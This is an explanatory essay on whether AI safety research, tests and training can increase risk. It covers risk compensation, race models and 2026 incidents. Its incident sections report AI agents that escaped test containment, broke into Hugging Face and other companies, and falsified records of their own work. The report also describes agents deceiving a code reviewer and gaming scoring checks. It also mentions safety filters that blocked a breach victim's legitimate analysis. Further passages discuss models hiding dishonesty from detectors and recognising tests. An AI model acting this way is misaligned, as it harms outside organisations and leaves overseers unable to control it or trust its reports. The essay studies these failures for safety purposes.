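On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

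Outsiders have little evidence about whether Anthropic delayed training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its October share sale, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger believes that a delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, but he doubts that it hurt the company much. Anthropic released new models in September and November, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

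An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. According to the same blog post, Amodei claimed that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is accurate, Anthropic was willing to lose ground to competitors even after it weakened its written promise to pause.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants for every company. One would expect this gap from a company that takes the danger seriously but doesn't want to fall behind.

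OpenAI describes a similar problem. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing the training of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It has promised to publish regular figures on how well its models predict text, which it considers the closest thing to a measure of their intelligence. These figures could make a joint limit easier to agree on and check. In the race model, they could also lead the company in front to take more risks if they showed that a rival was close behind.

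## Does safety research encourage riskier decisions by developers?

Research that makes AI systems safer also changes what companies are willing to do with them. A company may release a system it would otherwise have held back, or build a more powerful one. It may also fall behind a rival that ignores the research. The extra risk comes from how people respond to the research, so it can arise even when the research works as intended and does not improve capabilities.

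### Visible and unseen problems

A company has two main reasons to hold back a powerful AI system. The system may fail so often that nobody would buy it, or the company's leaders may fear that it will kill everyone, including them. Safety research weakens both reasons, which is dangerous if the research has fixed only the failures people could see without making the system safe.

The answer depends largely on whether failures get worse gradually as systems become more powerful. If they do, almost any research that reduces them does some good. But a system might look safe until it gains a particular ability, such as recognising when it is in training, and then suddenly become dangerous. In that case, fixing failures in earlier systems makes those systems profitable, and their good record leads companies to trust the next one.

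Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) turns this into advice about which problems to work on. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow a system's release until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well allow release while it remains unsolved. His examples of illegible problems, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, include the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

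Dai thinks work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value, because it leads to earlier release and so leaves less time for unseen problems. He thinks making an unseen problem visible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution. He also warns that research on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders recognise it, if other problems remain unseen.

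Suppose a new system has a visible problem with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe after release, and an unseen one with an independent 10% chance. If researchers fix the visible problem now, the company releases the system with a 10% risk of catastrophe.

If researchers don't fix the visible problem early, there is a 10% chance that the company releases its AI system anyway, at a risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. Otherwise the company waits two years until somebody fixes the visible problem, and in that time other researchers learn enough about the unseen problem to halve its risk to 5%. The total risk is then 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.3%, compared with 10% if the visible problem is fixed early. The early fix therefore raises the risk by 2.7 percentage points, even though it makes an immediate release much safer.

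The result changes if the company is more reckless or the wait achieves less. With the early fix, the risk is 10% in every case below.

| Chance of release despite the visible problem | Risk without the early fix, if waiting halves the unseen risk | Risk without the early fix, if waiting leaves the unseen risk unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 11.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 19.0% |

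Let r be the chance that the company releases the system despite the visible problem, v the visible risk, u the unseen risk now and w the unseen risk after the wait. The early fix raises the total risk if

(1 − r) × (u − w) > r × v × (1 − u)

The left side is the benefit of waiting, and the right side is the benefit of the fix when the company would have released the system anyway. With the figures above, the two are equal when r is about 22%.

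Leaders sometimes hold back a system because of a visible danger. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company was keeping from the public because people might use it to exploit security weaknesses. But the series also says that many companies' safety policies never mention ending a deployment, and that xAI had plausibly already violated its own policy. Companies therefore probably differ a lot in how likely they are to release a system despite a known problem, and competition may make all of them more likely to do so.

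It is also unclear how much waiting would achieve. Dai himself says that researchers and funders tend to overlook the same problems as leaders. If nobody is working on a problem, waiting two more years may barely reduce the risk from it.

Dai also anticipated an objection, based on Christiano's defence of preference training, that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving an unseen one. In the example, if the research that fixed the visible problem also lowered the unseen risk from 10% to 7%, the total risk would be 7%, slightly less than without the research. Dai replied that researchers should still ask whether even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

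Research is also one of the main ways people discover hidden problems. To show how safety work can create a false sense of security, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe in *Safeguarding the safeguards* a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp them. However, researchers discovered this trick by training robots on human judgements, and it is now a standard warning about that method.

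Guest and colleagues also suggest that the world may have benefited when Microsoft did not use existing methods to make its Sydney chatbot behave better. Sydney drew attention to alignment without doing much harm, whereas a well-behaved Sydney might have reassured people about later systems that the same methods could not control. They still think alignment work is extremely valuable. They recommend that outside auditors check systems, that researchers say whether a method is likely to work on more capable systems, and that companies keep the ability to withdraw a system after release.

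### The dangerous valley

A company that fully understands the risk of a catastrophe can still make a harmful decision, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Guest and colleagues call the result a dangerous valley.

Suppose releasing a system is profitable for a company if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but good for society only if the risk is below 0.1%. At a risk of 20%, the company doesn't release the system, so it endangers nobody. Safety research then lowers the risk to 5%, and the company releases it. The research has made the system four times safer but raised the risk to the world from zero to 5%. If the research had lowered the risk to 0.05%, the release would have been good for both the company and society.

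The example leaves out that if the company withholds the system, another company might later release something similar, or the same company might change its mind under pressure. In either case, there would have been some risk even without the research. Guest and colleagues' main remedy is to require a licence for risky systems, so that the company no longer decides alone how much risk is acceptable.

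### What happened with car safety

The valley is a case of risk compensation, taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or seem safer. The best-known example comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975). According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the rules he studied required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorbed the force of a crash.

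Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman found that the devices had not reduced deaths at all. His data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and drove less carefully.

Later work disputed this. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* objects that Peltzman used unsuitable death rates and poor proxy measures. Once corrected to separate cars from motorcycles, his model showed that regulation had reduced deaths and that pedestrian deaths had not changed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the direct effect of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" it.

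The behavioural response to a safeguard can be expressed as the share of the expected benefit that it offsets. If a safeguard would lower a risk by 1 percentage point with no change in behaviour, but riskier behaviour reduces that to 0.7 points, the offset is 30%. Peltzman's estimate was close to 100%. A safeguard increases risk overall only if the offset is more than 100%, which even Peltzman did not find for total deaths.

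Drivers on ordinary roads seem rarely to cancel out the full benefit of safety measures by taking more risks, but this may be more common in racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed, because going slightly faster can win them a race but gets an ordinary driver little more than an earlier arrival.

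AI companies are more like the racing drivers in this respect. They also have less reason to be careful, because the drivers risked their own lives, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't work for AI companies. However, the racing data is limited evidence, since it covers only one sport over one decade.

Safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in many fields without anyone worrying much about risk compensation. Most of it would have failed if people usually took enough extra risk to cancel out safety improvements. This is a good reason to expect, by default, that riskier decisions will offset only part of the benefit of safety research. It is weaker evidence for AI than for a new kind of car, because engineers and drivers can learn from accidents where they were too confident, while an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

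### When a developer offsets the whole benefit

A simple model in *Notes on risk compensation* shows how the offset could exceed 100% even without competition. Outside researchers do an amount S of safety work, and then a company chooses how capable to make its system, x. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−x/S), so more capability is more dangerous and more safety work makes any given capability less so. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at x + k, where k is the value of life without the system. It chooses x to maximise

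e^(−x/S) × (x + k)

A small increase in capability, x, raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(x + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The company stops adding capability when the two rates are equal, at x = S − k, or at zero if S is less than k. More safety work raises S, so each increase in capability adds less risk and the company chooses more capability.

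The table shows the results when k is 1. In the last column, x can't go above 3 because capability beyond that doesn't help the company.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen with no ceiling (x) | Risk with no ceiling | Risk with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 31% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 10% |

Once a company starts building, safety work always raises the risk unless there is a ceiling on what the company can gain from being more reckless. With a ceiling, the risk rises and then falls, as seems to have happened in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight safer, and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

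The size of these effects depends on the formula, and the company in the model does no safety work of its own. In the model, risk compensation is strong only if fear of a catastrophe is holding the company well below the capability it would otherwise choose. One commenter argued that no such restraint existed in AI at the time and perhaps never would, in which case safety work makes things safer. The post largely accepted this for the present, but predicted that restraint would become more important as systems became more powerful.

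By 2026 developers were showing some restraint, as the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate. Companies that are holding back can speed up when the danger seems smaller, so the argument from risk compensation is stronger now than when the post appeared.

The commenter also argued that, even if companies are holding back, much technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous a system is. This agreement makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company goes ahead while everyone else waits.

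### How competition changes the result

The safety-performance tradeoff model applies the same reasoning to several companies. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, which Nicholas Emery-Xu and Allan Dafoe also helped create, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance possible at each level of safety.

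A safety breakthrough makes an AI system safer at the same level of performance. Each company can keep the extra safety or give up some of it for more performance and a better chance of beating its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can leave AI systems as dangerous as they were before the breakthrough.

A formula from a related model shows how large the response must be. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

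odds = K × X^α / (performance)^θ

Here X is the computing power it spends on safety, and K and α describe how productive that spending is. The exponent θ measures how quickly safety falls as performance rises. Suppose a breakthrough multiplies K by m and the company leaves X unchanged. The risk is higher than before if

(new performance / old performance)^θ > m

If a company's odds of avoiding catastrophe are 9 to 1, its risk is 10%. A safety breakthrough that doubles the odds to 18 to 1 cuts the risk to 5.3%. If θ is 1 and the company responds by raising performance by 50%, the odds fall to 12 to 1 and the risk rises to 7.7%, which offsets about half the benefit. Doubling performance would cancel the benefit, and any larger increase would leave the risk higher than before the breakthrough. If θ is 2, a 41% increase is enough to cancel the benefit. In either case, a smaller increase would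 be enough if the company also spent less on safety after the breakthrough.

This condition specifies how far a company would have to go, but not whether it would choose to. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, competition can push the risk above its original level only if the breakthrough works equally well for systems at every performance level and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It is much more plausible that competition would offset a large part of the breakthrough's safety benefit, but not all of it.

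In the model, safety research always reduces the risk if companies already build the most capable systems they can, because they can't respond by building more capable ones. Oddly, this means small breakthroughs are most likely to reduce the risk among companies that don't care about safety, and least likely to among those that are fairly careful. Large breakthroughs help in both cases, because companies eventually reach the limit of what they can build. But if the research also raises that limit, as preference training arguably did by making systems more useful, companies can again offset some of the benefit.

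Other work supports the idea that rivals affect how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. In this model, safety research that brought a high risk down to a low one would restart a race. However, neither an experiment with a simple game nor a model can show how much real companies would respond.

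*Notes on risk compensation* recommends making systems safer at the capability level that companies were going to deploy anyway, without making much more capable systems equally safe. Dai worries most about research on the visible problems of systems close to release, a concern that applies when those problems are the only thing stopping the release. The two positions are compatible, because if a company is certain to release a system, fixing its visible problems lowers the risk and cannot bring about the release.

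### Careful companies that fall behind

A company can also ignore safety research altogether. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post, argues that this makes the research dangerous unless governments enforce it. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The post has four premises:

- companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI;
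- careful companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones;
- reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe;
- without strong advocacy and policy work, careful companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers develop.

New safeguards then slow down the careful companies, and under the first premise their disadvantage grows. The post concludes that the leading company is likely to be more reckless when safety research is strong and policy is weak than when both are weak. The best outcome is strong research together with rules that make every company use it.

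There is good evidence that companies adopt safeguards unevenly. In July 2026, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. The testers then proposed a minimum standard that included only defences other developers were already using, so the companies with weaker safeguards did not need new research to meet it.

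The second premise is harder to defend, and the post calls it perhaps the weakest. Tests take computing power, and a company that fails one may have to retrain its model. A careful company may also turn down profitable work. The post mentions Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and federal contractors could not use its products. Amodei's claim that Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos also suggests that caution can put a company at a disadvantage.

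But customers want reliable models, as the success of preference training suggests. Jensen and colleagues note that safety may cost a company little or nothing when buyers want only safe products, as with self-driving cars. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), models that reason in written steps perform better and are easier to oversee. Anthropic, the company best known for caution, was one of the two leading developers in 2026, which suggests that caution does not always slow a company down.

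Customers pay for safety they can notice, such as accurate answers and protection against data leaks. They have much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model would deceive its makers a year from now. The second premise is probably false for much of the work that makes products reliable, but true for many of the safeguards that matter most for catastrophic risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that some safer designs will perform worse.

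Even if all four premises are true, new safeguards do not necessarily raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building the first very powerful AI, and a reckless company has a 40% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company is first and 15% if the reckless one is, so the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%. Now suppose a new safeguard lowers the careful company's risk to 3% but slows it down. If each company then has a 50% chance of being first, the total risk is still 9%, so the safeguard raises it only if the careful company's chance falls below 50%.

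If the reckless company adopts part of the safeguard and lowers its risk to 13%, the careful company can lose up to 20 points before the total rises. According to the post, even the worst companies might adopt some safety research, but financial pressure makes this less likely. Careful companies may also drop a safeguard that becomes too burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. That would limit how far they fall behind, but it would also sacrifice the safety the research was meant to provide.

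Helping careful companies to keep up does not reliably reduce the risk. Jensen and colleagues modelled a subsidy for computing power and found that it typically reduces the risk when it goes to a company much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often raises the risk when the company is only somewhat more concerned.

The post favors more funding for lobbying and policy work, ideally without cutting research. Research still matters because a government can only require safeguards that somebody has developed. Some voluntary practices have already become law. For example, leading companies wrote safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them. If a rule follows within a year or two, uneven adoption has little time to change which company leads. If no rule follows, the argument depends on how much the safeguards slow down the companies that use them, which nobody has measured.

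## Can safety tests, safety training and warnings cause harm directly?

Competition and risk compensation raise the risk through people's decisions, but a safety measure can also cause harm directly. A test of whether an AI system can break into computers may end with the system breaking into a real one. Training that penalises bad behaviour may teach a model to hide it, and a warning about dangerous AI may end up in the next model's training data.

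### The attack on Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers check whether it could carry out or assist a serious attack. In a typical cybersecurity test, an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own using software tools) has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers often switch off the safeguards that customers would get, to find out the most a model can do. Since July 2026, four AI companies and a government institute have disclosed that agents in such tests acted against real people or organisations.

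The largest case was at OpenAI, which was using a test called ExploitGym to help decide what safeguards its models needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the AI agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another, but did both by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal software service. Investigators from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

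According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators.

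Other companies' safety measures made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then switched to a model that anyone can download and run.

Most of the trouble began with tasks that were very hard or impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they thought the scoring program would also check how they got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

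OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on this test. The company later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

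OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also isolated its test systems more strictly, and it paused some training while it made these changes.

### The other incidents

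OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The tests used practice systems built by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI companies. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

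In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, whose systems Mythos 5 then entered. It had considered that the internet might be real but convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

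Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests, notified the organisations it could reach and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. It resumed external tests about a month later with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

Meta's case also came from a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the model had exploited a weakness after Irregular, the testing contractor, mistakenly gave it internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during another Irregular test,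 and Google has confirmed the breaches (Willison, 2026). Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it tests how well models can find security weaknesses before they are released, and that it is reviewing its tests to make sure they stay contained.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise in late July. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it, who rejected the code.

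AISI found no harm from the incident, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is introducing live monitoring and better checks that agents can solve each task by permitted means. METR (2026) had found no attacks on outsiders in an initial scan of its own tests.

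### Whether the tests created the danger

The design of the tests explains much of what happened. OpenAI found that when its models had ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the breaches. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online.

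But OpenAI's agents had shown similar tendencies before, in training unrelated to cybersecurity. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It kept looking for a solution and tried to get around the restrictions on its internet access. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together, and that training also rewarded some complex forms of cheating. So the tendencies came largely from training, and a badly contained test let the agents act on them.

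Similar conditions could arise outside tests. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that personal AI agents connected through email and shared documents would provide what is needed for a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. The incidents are therefore a useful warning. But the model behind most of OpenAI's attack was a research prototype that the company never planned to release, so testing it did not keep a dangerous product off the market.

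A publicity stunt seems unlikely in OpenAI's case, although some commentators suspected one, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. METR's investigators also read or analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Their review supports the main facts, although OpenAI could redact it and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes.

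None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, even by the fairly low threshold in California's SB 53. The victims lost private data and spent time and money on repairs, and they had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers learned from the incidents that their isolation measures could fail, that agents could work together without permission, and that monitoring would have caught the largest attack early.

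They could have learned some of this from a well-contained test without hurting anyone. OpenAI's training runs had already revealed part of the problem by late May, but the company made its biggest changes only after an attack on another company. It seems to have responded more to the harm than to the earlier evidence. This supports publishing incidents, but it hardly justifies weak containment.

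Testing has negative efficacy only if escapes add more risk than the tests remove. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100,000 test runs lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. At the rate Anthropic found, those runs would include about four breaches. Testing would then raise the risk on balance only if each breach had, on average, more than about a 0.24% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance for the 2026 breaches was probably far lower. In AISI's exercise, one run in twelve led to unsanctioned action on the open internet. At that rate, the threshold would be only about a 1 in 800,000 chance of catastrophe per run with such action. More capable models are more likely to reach it. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

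### Training that hides a fault

The ExploitGym agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The agents expected someone to check how they had got their answers, which led many of them to disguise their cheating instead of stopping. Rewarding a model for passing a check during training can have the same effect.

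If training penalizes a model for each answer that a detector flags as dishonest, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by being dishonest in ways the detector misses. Both earn the same reward, so training may strengthen either.

Suppose 10 out of every 100 answers are dishonest and the detector flags 8 of them. If the developer uses the detector only to block answers, 2 dishonest answers reach users. If the developer also trains the model against the detector, 4 of the 8 flagged answers might become honest and the other 4 might become dishonest in a less obvious way that the detector misses. The model would then give 6 dishonest answers instead of 10, but all 6 would reach users, three times as many as with blocking alone.

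One precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for checking. OpenAI finds its software for monitoring models' reasoning valuable for this purpose, but the software could become much less useful if the company trained its models to satisfy it.

Ordinary safety training can also leave a fault that standard tests miss, even when the training doesn't use a detector. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then trained the model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, and the harmful answers almost disappeared in standard tests. But when the model received instructions like those in the original coding data, it still gave noticeably more harmful answers on two of the eight questions.

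The extra training reduced the fault even with those instructions, so it made the model safer. It could still raise the risk if the developer concluded from it that the fault was gone and the model was ready for a more dangerous job.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also found in 2025 that standard alignment training made their model behave well in chat, but that it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which faults that researchers had implanted in models survived several kinds of safety training. These results show that safety training can fail to remove a fault, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the fault worse.

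In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to scheme (secretly pursue their own aims). They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against secret actions before doing a task. In tests unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of secret rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%, though a few serious failures remained.

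The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered the models' written reasoning, the models broke the rules less often if they recognised a test and more often if they did not. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour, but the researchers could not say how much.

The researchers also saw awareness of testing rise during a capabilities-focused training run that included no anti-scheming training. More capable models may learn to recognise tests even without safety training, so critics cannot attribute all of the increase to safety work. Greater awareness of testing still makes later tests harder to interpret.

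Safety training can also make a model less faithful to the documents it works from. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with and without safety examples. On safety topics, removing the examples improved faithfulness by 2.2 percentage points after a first stage of training and 7.5 points after a second. On other topics, removing them slightly reduced faithfulness. The loss of faithfulness on safety topics is a real drawback, but the experiment gives no reason to think it makes catastrophe more likely.

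### Warnings in the training data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from text that includes stories about murderous computers, news about chatbots behaving badly, and safety research describing how an AI system might deceive its makers. Once a company tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AI systems in that text. The researcher Alex Turner called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. If he is right, detailed warnings about AI could make future systems more dangerous.

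In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of the idea. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus roughly 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well in the same kinds of situation for the other. These documents took many forms, including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

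The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions about situations that an AI assistant might face. Each question offered one good and one bad action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action before any further training.

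| Text the model read | Situations covered by the artificial documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of bad choices by only 6 percentage points in the situations they described, and had no effect elsewhere. A model that chose badly 51% of the time had no clear preference for bad behaviour, because random guessing would give 50%.

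Removing discussion of AI made a bigger difference, which suggests that ordinary text does contain something harmful. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including fiction, news and general discussion as well as safety research. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 14-point improvement came from removing researchers' warnings. If most of it came from removing stories about evil robots, asking safety researchers to publish less would achieve very little.

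Companies train their models further before release, so the effects that remain after that training matter more. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, using example conversations and human-style preferences, and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read about well-behaved AI still made bad choices less often than the model that had read ordinary text, at 9% compared with 34%.

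Bad examples spread throughout pretraining did no lasting harm. After further training, the model whose pretraining included them made fewer bad choices than the one pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it. They point to other experiments from 2025 in which exposure to toxic text helped make models safer. However, when they added documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after further training, so the timing of a warning in the training data may matter as much as the amount.

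### Filtering the warnings or adding better examples

Developers worried about warnings can remove them from the training data or add descriptions of AI systems behaving well. In these experiments, adding good examples worked much better, and also removing the warnings made little further difference. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. The models' average scores on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

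Many of the good examples described an AI system that considered a harmful action and decided against it. A model can't learn much from such an example if it has learned nothing about the harmful action, so removing every mention of misaligned AI could make these examples less effective. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a project called SafeLM that took a middle course by filtering some text, rewriting unsafe documents as safer ones and marking harmful passages with a special label.

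A more targeted remedy worked in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, where a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks began to misbehave in other situations too. Training on documents that broke the association between cheating and general bad behaviour stopped the misbehaviour from spreading. Tice and colleagues found that their examples of well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, so developers still need to find out which association causes the problem, even if they add many such examples.

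Filtering can also fail because harmless documents can teach a model to behave unsafely. In experiments from *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models gave unsafe answers after training on examples that were appropriate in their original context. Checking each document separately may therefore miss the problem.

The effect of warnings on the most capable models is hard to predict from these experiments. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were far smaller and chose between two written options, which is very different from working for days with access to real computers. Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each mixture of text, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They also left out the reinforcement learning that companies use to train reasoning models.

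The effect could be larger or smaller in advanced systems. Some research suggests that habits from pretraining become harder to change as models and their training data grow, but companies also give their best models far more training after pretraining than these small models received. A very capable system might also work out that deception would help it reach a goal, even if it had never read about the idea.

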